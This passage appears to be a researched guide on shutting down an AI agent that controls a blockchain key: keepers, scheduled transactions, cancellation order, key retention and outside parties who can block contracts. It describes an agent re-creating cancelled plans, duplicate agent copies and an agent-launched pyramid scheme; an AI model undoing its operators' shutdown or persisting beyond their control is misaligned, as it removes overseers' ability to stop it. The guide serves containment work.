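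Chainlink Automation probably closed as planned, though the public evidence is indirect. By late August, Chainlink had added a shutdown notice to its cancellation guide. But the app for managing upkeeps was still online in mid-November, with a banner in which Chainlink described the service as "being deprecated". Developers use that term both for services that have ended and for ones they merely advise against using. An operator can check a particular upkeep by looking up its forwarder on a block explorer. Calls after 31 July 2026 would mean something is still triggering it. If there are none, and the job was due to run in that period, the nodes have probably stopped.

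Owners had to recover their own money. Chainlink's guide explains how an administrator can still cancel an old upkeep and withdraw the LINK. It describes no way for anyone else to do this, so if the administrator key is lost, the LINK is probably stuck. Chainlink had handled an earlier round of closures the same way. After it paused some old registries in 2024, users could only migrate or cancel their upkeeps there, according to Chainlink's *Migrating upkeeps on paused registries* (2024).

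It is less clear what happened to prepaid balances at Gelato in 2026. When Gelato retired its older Automate service in 2024, users had to withdraw their remaining funds from its treasury themselves, according to its *Legacy Automate Migration Guide*. An operator who finds an old Gelato job should therefore also check for a leftover balance.

A third company, Cobo, closed Argus, a service that ran trading bots, on 25 March (Cobo, 2026). It asked customers to withdraw the money they had deposited for gas, to stop and delete every bot "to prevent any unexpected behavior", and to revoke the permissions that Argus held over their wallets. An operator is most likely to overlook the last request, but such permissions can remain active after a service closes, as the old BarnBridge approvals did.

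These closures show that an on-chain program can stop running even if its contract is permanent, because its trigger may be a service that the owner can shut down. The weekly-purchase contract will stay on Ethereum as long as Ethereum exists, but it will make no purchases if the only service that can call it has gone out of business.

A closure stops a job only if nobody else may call the contract. If the contract accepts calls only from a Gelato address or a Chainlink forwarder, the job stops when that company closes, but it can resume if an admin adds a new caller to the contract's list. KeeperHub and Chainlink both tell migrating customers to do this. If the contract accepts calls from anyone, the closure removes only the regular caller, and others can still trigger the job. In either case, the plan and its money remain in the contract, so the operator should still cancel the plan.

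### Where the jobs went

The agent or someone else may have moved the agent's old job to a new service. An operator who finds a cancelled upkeep or a Gelato task that no longer runs should ask the developers what, if anything, replaced it.

Chainlink's replacement is the Chainlink Runtime Environment, or CRE. The customer writes a program called a workflow and uploads it to Chainlink's nodes. A workflow can start on a schedule, as often as every 30 seconds, or when a contract records a certain event. According to Chainlink, it can also start when another program sends it a web request, which Gelato didn't offer. A forgotten second copy of an agent could therefore start a workflow that has no schedule, if the copy has the right credentials.

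Several nodes run the workflow independently, agree on a result and sign a report. A contract on the blockchain checks the signatures before it passes the instruction on. The customer can pause or delete the workflow with a single command, and Chainlink's web interface shows whether it is active. Stopping a workflow therefore requires access to the right account. This may be easier than finding an upkeep administrator's key, since an organisation can give several people access.

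Many older contracts are written to receive the call that Automation used to send. For these, Chainlink supplies a contract called AutomationReceiver, which takes the signed report and makes the old call. Its administrator must use the setCallAllowed function to approve each contract and function it may call. An operator without access to the CRE account therefore has a second place to intervene, because the receiver's administrator can presumably withdraw approval with the same function. The operator should also check whether the receiver accepts reports from only one workflow, because the check on the workflow's identity is optional, although Chainlink warns developers against leaving the receiver open to other workflows.

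A single workflow can act on several chains. Chainlink's *Changelog* reports that Chainlink added full support for Solana in October 2026, so a workflow can start when a Solana program records an event. The operator should check the workflow's settings to see which chains it uses, because it may not act only on the chain where somebody first noticed it.

BGD Labs' migration for Aave shows how little a pause can achieve. Aave Robot is a set of jobs that carry out routine steps on the lending platform, such as moving an approved governance proposal to its next stage. BGD Labs moved the jobs on 11 chains to CRE and left those on seven others, including Ethereum and Base, on Chainlink Automation. One address can pause the robots on every chain, and another contractor monitors the account that pays for the CRE jobs. But anyone may carry out the same steps by hand, so pausing the robots or letting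 the account run out of money would not stop a stranger from doing so. This openness keeps Aave from depending on one company, but it is an obstacle for an operator trying to stop an agent's contract.

KeeperHub, which also offers to take over Gelato jobs, instead gives each customer a wallet whose key is split between several parties, and workflows send their transactions from that wallet. Disabling the workflow stops the calls, but whoever controls the wallet could still call the contract directly, so the operator should add the wallet to the list of addresses whose keys need checking. KeeperHub also lets AI agents connect through the Model Context Protocol. An agent may therefore have been a KeeperHub customer in its own right, and the operator should look for KeeperHub credentials among the agent's tools.

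The remaining option is a home-made keeper, which, according to KeeperHub, involves a server, a timed command (a cron job) and a wallet to pay for gas. This is the easiest kind of keeper to stop, because it stops when its server is shut down. It is also the easiest to forget, because it may run on a different machine from the agent, under the account of a developer who has since left, and no company will send a closing notice for it.

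### Contracts that pay whoever calls them

Some contracts pay a reward to whoever calls them, so they have no hired keeper. The purchase plan in the opening example worked this way. Many people run software that searches the blockchain for such rewards and claims them within seconds. The operator can't dismiss these callers because nobody employs them.

Loans are the most common case. On a lending platform such as Aave, a borrower deposits collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the debt and take slightly more than that amount in collateral. This is called liquidation. Suppose an agent deposits $1,000 of ether and borrows $600, and the platform allows liquidation once the debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's value. If the ether's value falls below $750, a stranger could repay $300 of the debt and, with a 5% bonus, receive $315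 of ether.

An open loan becomes more dangerous when the agent stops. While running, the agent could add collateral or repay the loan if the collateral's price fell. Once it stops, nobody is watching the loan, and interest keeps adding to the debt. The operator can end the risk by repaying the loan. This may be possible without the agent's key, because many lending platforms let anyone repay another person's debt, but withdrawing the collateral still requires the key.

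Harvest rewards work on a smaller scale. A yield vault is a contract that pools deposits, invests them and periodically has to collect and reinvest the earnings. Many vaults give a small share of the earnings to whoever triggers this. If the earnings are 200 dollars and the caller's share is half a per cent, the caller receives one dollar, which the depositors pay out of their earnings. An agent's deposit stays in this cycle until somebody withdraws it with the agent's key. Other depositors will keep the vault going anyway, so the operator should aim to withdraw the agent's money, not to stop the harvests.

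Keep3r, which launched in 2020, is halfway between a reward and a hired service. A developer registers a contract as a job and supplies credits, which Keep3r uses to pay the keepers who do the work. Keepers must also register, and some jobs require them to lock up a deposit first. The job's owner can add credits directly or lock up tokens in a trading pool, which earns the job new credits over time. An operator who finds a Keep3r job almost out of credits should check for locked tokens, because these can replenish the credits without another payment. Withdrawing the tokens requires the job owner's key.

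All these callers act for profit, so the timing of the next call depends on the gas price. Suppose the weekly purchase pays the caller 50 cents and uses 200,000 units of gas. If gas on Ethereum costs 10 billionths of an ether per unit and an ether is worth $3,000, the call costs $6 and nobody will make it. If the gas price falls below about 0.8 billionths of an ether, the call becomes profitable and the purchase goes through. On a chain like Base, where the gas for this call costs a fraction of a cent, it is profitable nearly all the time. A plan that has missed several weeks on Ethereum may still execute when gas prices drop, for example on a quiet weekend.

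Some callers will spend more on gas than they earn in reward, because they benefit from the action itself. If an agent's contract owes somebody 500 dollars and releases the money only when called, the recipient will pay six dollars in gas to call it. The operator should therefore ask who benefits from the action as well as who earns the reward.

### Chains with built-in scheduling

On a few blockchains, the network itself can start a contract without an outside caller. Someone who searches for a keeper on these chains will find none, even if the next action is due in an hour.

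The Internet Computer is a blockchain on which a contract can set its own timer and pay for its own computation from a prepaid balance of units called cycles. Addresses called controllers can stop or delete the contract, and the list of controllers is public. If the agent was the only controller, the operator needs its key. If the list is empty, nobody can stop the contract this way, and it runs until the network freezes it because its cycles are nearly gone. Anyone can add cycles, as with a Chainlink upkeep. Contracts on the Internet Computer can also have the network sign transactions for other chains, including Bitcoin and Ethereum. An Ethereum transaction that looks as though a person or a server signed it may therefore come from a timer on the Internet Computer, and the operator has to stop the timer there.

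Hedera, another network, lets users submit a transaction for later. The network stores it until the required people have signed it or its set time arrives, and charges an account that the creator named as payer. The creator can also name an admin key that can delete the transaction. Without one, the transaction stays in place until it executes or expires, at most about two months later. If the payer's account is empty when the transaction is due to execute, it fails. Hedera has since extended scheduling to contracts, so a contract may schedule its own next call each time it runs. The operator should then check the code for this rather than rely on the expiry date.

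Flow introduced scheduled transactions in 2025. An account schedules code to run at a set time and pays the fee in advance. The account's owner can cancel the run before then and get part of the fee back. Draining the account after paying the fee won't stop the next run, but it can stop later ones, because each new run of a repeating job requires another fee when it is scheduled.

| Trigger | Who pays for the call | Who can stop it | What ends it otherwise |
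|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlink upkeep | The upkeep's prepaid LINK | Its administrator | A balance below the minimum, or the end of the service |
| CRE workflow | The customer's CRE account | Anyone with management access to the account | An unfunded account, or the end of the service |
| KeeperHub workflow | The customer, usually through the wallet | The account holder | An empty wallet, or the end of the service |
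| Home-made keeper | The wallet on its server | Whoever runs the server | An empty wallet |
| Liquidation | The borrower, out of the collateral | Anyone who repays the loan, where the platform allows it | Nothing, while the loan is open |
| Harvest reward | The vault's depositors | For the agent's share, whoever can withdraw its deposit | Earnings too small to attract callers |
| Keep3r job | The job's credits | The job's owner | No credits and no locked tokens to renew them |
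| Internet Computer timer | The contract's cycles | Its controllers, if it has any | Too few cycles |
| Hedera scheduled transaction | The named payer | The holder of its admin key, if there is one | Execution, expiry or an empty payer account |
| Flow scheduled transaction | The account that scheduled it, in advance | The account's owner | Execution, unless the code schedules another run |

In every row, someone who can cancel the plan in the contract itself can also make the call pointless, whoever sends it.

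A company can also own a blockchain. Polygon Labs ran Polygon zkEVM, which was separate from the main Polygon chain, and Polygon reports that zkEVM has produced no blocks since 3 July 2026. No keeper, reward or timer can start a contract there now, and no one can use an approval that an agent left behind. But Polygon lets people who held assets there in a key-controlled wallet recover them on Ethereum, so anyone with a copy of an agent's key may still be able to claim any money the agent had there.

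## Stopping the agent in the right order: a worked example

The agent's signing key makes it dangerous, but most of the cancellations on the operator's list need that key. It is therefore safer to begin by making sure that only the operator can use the key, and to keep it until almost the end. Destroying it first would stop the agent from signing anything new, but would also make permanent every arrangement that only that key could cancel.

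The operator can suspend the agent's process at once, because it can be resumed if the suspension was a mistake. Destroying a key is irreversible, so it has to wait until the inventory is finished. This order is consistent with two pieces of published advice that seem to conflict on how fast to act. Immunefi's *How to Run a War Room*, written for teams whose contracts are under attack, recommends pausing the contracts on any credible sign of trouble, because a false alarm does little harm and a slow response can cost millions. Doppler (2026), which sells software for managing passwords and keys, lists revoking a credential before mapping what depends on it as a common mistake.

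### An invented agent

The agent in this example is fictional, and so are its figures. It manages money from one key-controlled address on Ethereum, and its key is in a settings file on a rented server. At 10:00 on a Wednesday, its operator decides to shut it down. The inventory lists five items:

| Item | Money involved | Next due |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that buys $500 of ether a week, with 26 weeks left | $13,000 | Monday |
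| Stream that pays a data supplier $1,000 a month, with five months left | $5,000 | In nine days |
| Unlimited approvals for two exchange contracts | $4,000 in stablecoins in the wallet | Any time |
| Vault whose only administrator is the agent's key | $12,000 | No date |
| Instruction to move the vault's money into an untested lending pool, queued on Tuesday behind a 48-hour timelock | The same $12,000 | Thursday, 09:00 |

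The totals below depend on the following assumptions. The plan and the stream already hold their money, so emptying the wallet would stop neither. A keeper job with enough prepaid credit for all 26 purchases triggers the plan, and anyone else may trigger it too. The supplier collects each payment when it falls due. Once the 48 hours are up, anyone can execute the queued instruction, and the lending pool's developers have a reason to because they want the deposit. Only the agent's address can cancel the plan, the stream or the queued instruction, and after a cancellation the money stays in the contract until that address withdraws it.

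### Suspending the process and securing the key

The operator first suspends the agent process, for example by freezing the rented machine or cutting its network connection. This prevents new signatures but preserves the program's memory, its logs and, if the key is sealed in an enclave, the only means of signing. An operator who has no inventory yet should still do this first because, as TON warns, an agent can spend its wallet's whole balance before the owner reacts. The operator should also switch off automatic restarts, because many hosting services restart stopped programs.

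Next, the operator copies the logs to a machine that the agent could never write to, and records who copied them and when. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends preserving the integrity and provenance of such logs. It also says that some organisations let an intruder continue in a monitored environment to gather evidence, and warns that delaying containment can be dangerous. Letting a misbehaving agent run to see what it does next carries the same risk.

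To take sole control of the key, the operator copies it to a clean device and signs a test message with the copy. Only then is it safe to delete the key from the server, change the server and hosting passwords, and remove everyone else's access. The operator also needs a new address to receive the money. Trust Wallet's *What to do if your wallet is compromised* advises scanning a device for malware before creating a wallet on it, because malware could capture the new wallet's secret phrase too.

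Typing the key into a command is risky because many computers save the commands typed into them. Chainlink's sample commands for cancelling an upkeep include the raw key, but they also work with an encrypted key file or a hardware wallet, a small device that signs without revealing the key.

If a wallet service holds the key, the operator can block the agent's credential without losing their own login. According to Alchemy, Cobo lets an owner freeze an agent's permissions instead of revoking them, and Turnkey lets the owner turn on a rule that denies the agent's requests. Freezing suits the first few minutes, when the operator may not yet know what depends on the agent.

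### Cancelling what is due soonest

Ethereum processes an address's transactions in numerical order, so one stuck transaction holds up all those behind it. *How Auto-Revoking Works Under the Hood* (Kalis, 2026) explains how Revoke.cash avoids this when it revokes approvals for customers. Revoke.cash sends urgent revocations from one wallet and ordinary ones from another, resends any that go missing and raises the fee on any that get stuck. An operator whose cancellations must all come from the agent's address has only one queue. The operator should therefore send the most urgent cancellation first, with a high fee, and wait for the network to process it before sending the next.

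In the example, that is the vault instruction, which anyone can execute in 23 hours. Patka's *Runbook*, a template for dealing with stolen keys, puts the check for pending timelocks in the fourth step, after replacing the key. That is too late for an agent, because an instruction may be due within the hour and the old key may be the only one that can cancel it. The address that queued an instruction can often cancel it too. In a ready-made timelock from OpenZeppelin, a company whose code many developers build on, the addresses allowed to propose instructions at setup can also cancel them.

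The operator then cancels the purchase plan, which is due to run on Monday, and the payment stream. Next, the operator cancels the keeper job. Its calls would do nothing without the plan, but an overlooked copy of the agent could create a new plan and point the funded job at it.

Approvals have no due date because a spender can use one at any moment. Both spenders in this example are established exchanges, so the operator revokes the approvals after the dated items but before withdrawing any money into the wallet they cover. If a spender is unfamiliar or was recently hacked, the operator should revoke its approval first. The operator should also revoke both approvals first if the plan's contract automatically refunds its $13,000 on cancellation, because the money would arrive in a wallet that both spenders can empty.

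Each revocation is a separate transaction on the chain where the approval exists. ENS, which runs Ethereum's naming system, puts the usual wait at 12 to 24 seconds. Disconnecting the wallet from an exchange's website doesn't revoke anything, as MetaMask's *How to revoke smart contract allowances/token approvals* points out. MetaMask also suggests overwriting an approval by sending a new one with the same nonce, but this can only work while the first is still pending.

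### Handing over the vault

The operator now pauses the vault, after checking what its pause function covers. *Incident Response Recommendations*, a guide for smart-contract developers, advises assessing how a pause would affect other contracts. A pause can also affect the operator, because some vaults block withdrawals while paused. In that case, the operator should withdraw the money first. This example assumes the administrator can still withdraw once the vault is paused.

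Transferring the admin role takes more care than pausing. OpenZeppelin's *Access Control* describes several versions of the role. In the simplest, one transaction moves the role to any address, so a mistyped address can mean permanently losing control of the contract. A safer version requires the new administrator to accept the role, proving that someone can sign for the new address. The strictest also requires a delay between the two steps, set at three days in OpenZeppelin's sample code. The invented vault uses this version with the same delay, so a transfer started on Wednesday at 11:00 can't finish before Saturday at 11:00.

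During those three days, the agent's address is still the administrator, and anyone with its key can cancel the transfer. Calling the function that renounces the role would leave the vault with no administrator, so nobody could pause it or withdraw from it again. An operator in a hurry may mistake that function for a solution.

The agent's address may also have lesser roles, such as the right to change the vault's fee. Transferring the main role doesn't remove these, so the new administrator has to find them in the contract's event log and revoke them.

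### Withdrawing the money and retiring the key

Revoking approvals doesn't affect tokens the agent has deposited somewhere, according to Revoke.cash's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the operator has to withdraw those separately. In the example, the operator withdraws $13,000 from the plan, $5,000 from the stream and $12,000 from the vault, then sends that and the $4,000 already in the wallet to the new address, for a total of $34,000. The operator leaves the ether in the wallet to pay the transaction fees for the last steps.

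| When | Transactions from the agent's address | Gas units, invented |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 10:40 | Cancel the queued vault instruction | 40,000 |
| 10:45 | Cancel the plan and the stream | 110,000 |
| 10:50 | Cancel the keeper job | 80,000 |
| 10:55 | Revoke both approvals | 60,000 |
| 11:00 | Pause the vault and start the transfer of its admin role | 100,000 |
| 11:10 | Withdraw from the plan, stream and vault, and send $34,000 to the new address | 285,000 |
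| Saturday, after 11:00 | Withdraw the keeper job's balance, then send away the leftover ether | 91,000 |

The total is 766,000 units of gas. At 10 billionths of an ether per unit and $3,000 per ether, that costs about $23, or $230 if the gas price rises tenfold. The $23 estimate is probably high. At the same prices, revoking one approval costs 90 cents, but according to Kalis, Revoke.cash delays non-urgent revocations by up to a day if they would cost more than 20 cents. It is unlikely to have set that limit if most revocations cost more.

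On Saturday the new address accepts the admin role, and the operator checks every item on the inventory. The operator moves the leftover ether last, since any further correction from the agent's address would need it. The operator should retire the key only after that.

The best way to retire a key is to store it offline rather than delete it. Money may still arrive at the old address, and an overlooked permission may turn up that only this key can revoke. Ethereum has no way to disable the key of an ordinary address. *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024) proposes one for addresses that have adopted contract code. But as *EIP-8151* (2026) points out, some token contracts and Permit2 would still accept the disabled key's signatures, and nobody can update those contracts. *EIP-8151* proposes changing how Ethereum checks signatures so that those contracts would reject them too.

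### Three shutdowns compared

The table compares the results of the full order with those of two alternatives. In the first, the operator would have killed the process on Wednesday and done nothing more. In the second, the operator would also have wiped every copy of the key. The comparison assumes that nobody abuses the approvals or the key.

| | Process killed | Process killed and key destroyed | Full order |
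|---|---|---|---|
| Future purchases | $13,000 | $13,000 | None |
| Future stream payments | $5,000 | $5,000 | None |
| Total still spent | $18,000 | $18,000 | None |
| Ether from the purchases | In a wallet the operator can use | In a wallet nobody can use | None bought |
| $4,000 in the wallet | Exposed to both exchange contracts and to anyone with the key | Exposed to both exchange contracts, and nobody can move it to safety | At the new address |
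| $12,000 in the vault | In the untested pool from Thursday, though the operator can withdraw it | In the untested pool from Thursday, and nobody can withdraw it | At the new address |
| Out of the operator's reach | $5,000 | $34,000 | About $23 in gas |

Destroying the key doesn't reduce the spending, and the loss grows from $5,000 to $34,000. The operator who only killed the process can still recover by carrying out all the steps in order, even late, but loses one stream payment for each month of delay. Each week of delay also converts another $500 into ether.

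The totals would be different if the plan drew on the wallet instead of holding its own money. The $4,000 in the wallet would pay for eight purchases, and later ones would fail until somebody deposited more. If only the keeper could call the plan and the keeper's service closed, the purchases would stop. But with the key destroyed, the $13,000 would be stuck in the plan, so the operator would lose it whether or not the purchases stopped.

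### How a shutdown goes wrong

If the agent process is still signing, it competes with the operator for the same transaction numbers. The operator gets errors about a number already in use or a replacement fee that is too low, and the block explorer shows transactions the operator didn't send. The agent may also undo cancellations. For example, an agent instructed to maintain a weekly purchase could set up a new plan when the old one is cancelled. After stopping the process properly, the operator should go through the whole inventory again, because cancelled items may be back.

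Running out of gas midway is easier to recognise, because the wallet software will not send the next transaction or leaves it pending. Suppose the agent's address had only 0.004 ether on Wednesday. At the example's gas price, that pays for 400,000 units of gas, enough for everything up to the start of the admin transfer. The three contracts would still hold $30,000. At twice the price, the ether would run out before the keeper job and the approvals. The operator should calculate the total gas cost beforehand and add ether from another wallet, with a margin for price rises and failed transactions, which also use gas.

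The operator may notice a second copy of the agent only after stopping the first. The signs include new transactions from the agent's address, continuing charges from the AI model's provider, and refused requests in a wallet service's log after the operator has blocked the credential. NIST recommends checking other potential targets, as well as the known ones, for signs of an incident, since it may otherwise continue there indefinitely. For an agent, the other places to check include test servers, old backups and developers' own computers.

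Somebody else may have the key even if no second copy of the agent is running. Revoke.cash's *Seed Phrase Compromise* lists the warning signs: tokens disappear on several chains, money leaves within seconds of arriving, and other addresses from the same secret phrase are affected. In that case the usual order is dangerous, because the thief's software would take both the ether added for gas and the $13,000 withdrawn from the plan into the wallet.

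Wallet companies disagree about whether to move the funds or revoke approvals first in this situation. Trust Wallet moves the funds first, while OneKey revokes first but acknowledges that this may not be enough if the key is exposed. Trust Wallet's order is better for a stolen key, because a thief who can sign doesn't need an approval. Leaving money in the plan isn't safe either, because the thief can cancel the plan. Money in the plan or the vault should go straight to the new address if the contract allows it. If it doesn't, the operator needs specialist help to withdraw the money and move it on before the thief can react. Revoke.cash refers people with large sums at risk to a hotline run by Flashbots.

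The last failure comes from cancelling a useful job. Suppose the agent also had the loan from the earlier liquidation example, with $600 borrowed against $1,000 of ether and the debt limited to 80% of the collateral's value. A keeper job adds $200 of ether if the collateral falls to $800. The operator cancels this job along with everything else, and by Friday ether has dropped 26%. The debt is now 81% of the $740 collateral, so a stranger liquidates part of the loan. If the job had run, the collateral would have been worth $925 and the debt would have been only 65% of it.

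Revoking an approval can do the same damage if the job draws its extra collateral from the wallet. The warning sign is a falling health factor, a figure many lending platforms publish for each loan. In this example, it equals the collateral's value times 0.8, divided by the debt. It starts at 1.33, and liquidation becomes possible below 1. The operator should repay the loan before cancelling the job or revoking the approval that protects it, and should watch the health factor until the loan is repaid.

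### When the shutdown is complete

NIST recommends declaring the end of an incident on the basis of criteria and writing a report on what happened. For the invented agent, somebody other than the person who did the work should confirm the following, using the blockchain and the service providers' records rather than what the wallet app displays:

- No copy of the process is running or set to restart, and the model's provider has received no requests from the agent since Wednesday morning.
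- The plan, the stream and the vault are empty, both allowances are zero, and the queued instruction is no longer pending.
- The keeper job is cancelled. The new address is the vault's administrator, and the agent's address has no role left in it.
- The agent's address has sent no transactions beyond those on the operator's own list.
- Every signature in the agent's log has been used, has expired or is void.
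- A simulated purchase fails, and so does a simulated execution of the vault instruction. (Blockchain software can run a call without sending it.)

The simulations need repeating after the original due times. A purchase simulated on Saturday might fail only because it isn't due until Monday.

If the log is too incomplete to confirm the fifth point, the operator can report that all known arrangements are cancelled, but not that the agent is fully shut down.

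NIST also recommends monitoring systems after an incident but gives no fixed period, so the operator has to set one from the dates in the inventory. In the example, daily checks make sense for the first ten days, which include the vault instruction's due time on Thursday, the end of the admin transfer's delay on Saturday, the purchase date on Monday and the stream's next payment date. After that, weekly checks for the rest of the plan's 26 weeks should catch a duplicate plan or a missed payment. The operator should continue them for longer if any signature in the log expires after the 26 weeks.

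An automatic alert for activity at the old address costs little, and the operator should leave it on for as long as anyone might still send money there.

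## What outsiders can stop when nobody can sign

Every step in that order needs the agent's key. If the key is lost, sealed in an enclave or in unknown hands, the operator of the trading agent from the opening example can't cancel the three remaining purchases, and the contract still holds 3,000 dollars of stablecoin. Other people can still interfere, because the plan depends on a token issuer, a network that processes transactions and somebody willing to call the contract. Most of them can only block something the plan needs, not cancel it, and some would have to disrupt strangers' business to do so.

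### Stablecoin issuers and exchanges

Stablecoin issuers have the most precise control. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, can each block an address by adding it to a list that their token's contract checks at every transfer. A blocked address can neither send nor receive USDC. Tether's contract on Ethereum checks only the sender, so a blocked address can still receive USDT but can't send it. Either freeze also blocks transfers made through token approvals and signed orders, because an approved spender can't take tokens from a blocked address.

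To stop the purchases, the issuer has to freeze the address that holds the stablecoin. In the opening example, that is the plan's contract. Freezing the wallet would not stop any purchases, because it only receives ether. Freezing the contract affects nobody else if it holds only this agent's money. But if it also holds the savings of 200 other customers, they would all lose access to their money, and an issuer is unlikely to accept that to protect 3,000 dollars.

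If the plan sold ether for USDC instead, the issuer could stop the sale by freezing the wallet. The contract couldn't deliver the USDC, so the whole transaction would fail and the ether would stay in place. Freezing the wallet wouldn't stop a sale for USDT, because a frozen wallet can still receive USDT. If the plan swapped ether for a token without a freeze function, no issuer could stop the swap.

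Once a stablecoin issuer decides to freeze funds, it can do so within minutes. After a thief took about $600 million from the Poly Network in August 2021, Tether froze about $33 million of it the same day. The thief then converted other stablecoins into DAI, which has no freeze function. But issuers usually wait for a police request or a court order, and an operator who has lost the key can't prove ownership of an address by signing a message. Exchange records showing who funded the address are the most likely substitute.

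A freeze doesn't return the money either. Tether can destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements at another address, so it could in principle restore funds to an owner who has lost the key. USDC at a frozen address generally stays there until Circle lifts the freeze.

An exchange can cancel orders on its own books and freeze a customer's account, but it can't prevent a contract from paying out. It can hold the proceeds only if they reach an account it manages. TRM Labs' *Tracking an Iteration in Crypto Investment Schemes* notes that exchanges may also choose to limit their dealings with suspect investment contracts. Exchanges can help most when an unknown keyholder is moving the agent's money and has to cash it out. Marino and Juels point out that such a person can use a mixer or an exchange with lax identity checks. Exchanges may also freeze the accounts of customers who received some of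 the money innocently.

### Keepers, price feeds, hosts and websites

A keeper company doesn't need anyone's key to stop calling a contract, as the closures of 2026 showed. But this doesn't help when anyone may call the contract, as in the opening example.

Some contracts also need a current price from an oracle, a service that supplies outside data. Hu and Fangting suggest that people might contain an agent they can't switch off through websites, stablecoin issuers, and oracles that refuse service. If the price feed stops, a well-written contract will stop trading, but a poorly written one may continue at the last known price. Stopping the feed also affects every other contract that uses it, so it's a poor way to stop a single plan.

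Model and hosting providers can stop the agent process within minutes of deciding to, but its contracts and permissions remain. A host that shuts down an enclave may also destroy the last remaining way to sign.

Taking down a website makes no difference to a keeper, which calls the contract directly. It matters for contracts that wait for the public to call them, because most people wouldn't know how to do that without a web page. Forsage and Tornado Cash, both deployed by people, show how much a takedown can achieve. They are relevant to agents because a blockchain executes a contract the same way whoever deployed it. Marino and Juels use a pyramid scheme launched by an agent as their running example of harm that could continue after the agent is inactive, and Juels had earlier helped to study a real pyramid scheme.

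### Forsage

Forsage was a pyramid scheme that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum from 31 January 2020 and later on other blockchains. Newcomers paid at least 0.05 ether and earned money mainly by recruiting others. In *Forsage*, Kell, Yousaf and colleagues (2021) traced 721,000 ether (about 226 million dollars) through the first contract in its first year and found that about 88 per cent of participants lost money.

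The contract has only two functions that change anything. One registers a new member and the other sells an existing member a higher level, so no function can close the scheme. Each payment went straight to earlier members, which left no pool of money to seize. The contract needed no keeper to trigger it, because each new victim made the call and paid the gas.

Officials acted several times:

| Date | Official action | What continued |
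|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | The Philippine securities regulator ordered Forsage to stop | Thousands more people joined, and the founders kept promoting it |
| March 2021 | Montana's securities regulator issued a similar order | The contract was still among Ethereum's twenty busiest that spring |
| August 2022 | The American securities regulator, the SEC, charged 11 people | The original contracts still accepted money two weeks later |
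| February 2023 | A US grand jury indicted the four founders | The code remained on the blockchains |

Forsage's growth is weak evidence of what an abandoned contract would do, because the scheme had a staffed business behind it for most of this period. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Vladimir Okhotnikov et al*, the founders controlled Forsage until mid-2022. The SEC (2022) alleged that the defendants kept promoting the scheme after the first two orders, in YouTube videos and by other means. The claim that thousands joined after the Philippine order comes from CoinGeek's *Montana regulator issues cease and desist order against Forsage scam* (2021).

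Moneyness' *How to stop Forsage, Meta Force and other smart contract pyramid schemes* (2022) provides better evidence on the code. It reported in mid-August that the original contracts were far less popular than before but still took in new money, as their two functions would lead one to expect. The SEC asked for injunctions, repayment and fines, all of which apply to people.

The Forsage founders have been slow to reach court. The Department of Justice's *Forsage Founders Indicted in $340M DeFi Crypto Scheme* put the total taken at about $340 million. In May 2026 Thailand extradited one founder, Olena Oblamska, who pleaded not guilty, according to The Block's *Alleged Forsage co-founder extradited from Thailand, pleads not guilty* (2026). The other three were still at large. By June the court had moved the trial to 10 November 2026.

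Publicity may have worked faster. Forsage's ringleader had started a successor, Meta Force, which took in more than $42 million of DAI in about a month. According to Moneyness, deposits began to slow the day after the SEC announced its charges. Pyramid schemes run out of recruits anyway, so the timing suggests but doesn't prove that the announcement caused the slowdown.

High gas prices also helped regulators curb Forsage, and Moneyness reports that they drove its founders to cheaper blockchains. Kell and colleagues put the average fee for a Forsage transaction at 0.0116 ether, nearly a quarter of the minimum price of joining. An operator can't count on high fees to limit an agent's contract on a low-cost chain.

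A similar contract left behind by an agent would probably have no promoters, so it might attract few people. But no one could delete it, and anyone could start advertising it again.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of contracts that help people hide where their crypto came from. Users deposit a standard amount into a pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so observers can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury alleged that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019.

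Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. Tether declined to freeze anything there without a request from law enforcement. Neither company could have frozen the ether in the pools, which was worth far more.

Usage fell sharply. *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a 2024 study by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that transaction volume dropped by about 72 per cent and stayed low. According to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*, the analysis firm Chainalysis measured a 68 per cent drop in incoming money over the first 30 days. Chainalysis added that the main website had gone but the contracts could run indefinitely.

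Sanctions reduced use of Tornado Cash but did not end it. Brownworth and colleagues found that the amount of money left in the pools later rose above the earlier level in all but the largest denomination. Larger pools hide a mixer's users better. By August 2024 use was rising again, according to Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024).

The same study followed the transactions through Ethereum, where specialist firms called builders assemble most blocks, the batches in which the network processes transactions. A validator, one of the computers that maintain the chain, then proposes one of these blocks, usually the one that pays it most. Users reacted most strongly to the sanctions, followed by builders and then validators. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose over the period, even though fewer builders were willing to include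 them. After a court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, several large builders began refusing these transactions, and two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included them.

Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile because it depended on so few firms, which is a fair warning to users of Tornado Cash. But someone trying to stop a scheduled action needs nearly all builders and validators to refuse it. If those responsible for 90 per cent of blocks reject a transaction, it waits about ten blocks on average, or two minutes. At 99 per cent the average wait is still only 20 minutes, which would hardly matter for a weekly purchase.

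Some builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions, which the study attributes to conviction and to doubts about whether the sanctions were lawful. Money doesn't seem to explain it, since blocks with those transactions tended to earn lower fees.

The doubts proved justified when six users sued. On 26 November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that Tornado Cash's immutable contracts were not property that the Treasury could block (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The developers had permanently given up the power to change these contracts, so nobody owned them or could keep others out. Tornado Cash also had contracts that somebody could still alter, but the users had based their suit on the immutable ones (Morgan Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash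 Sanctions*, 2024).

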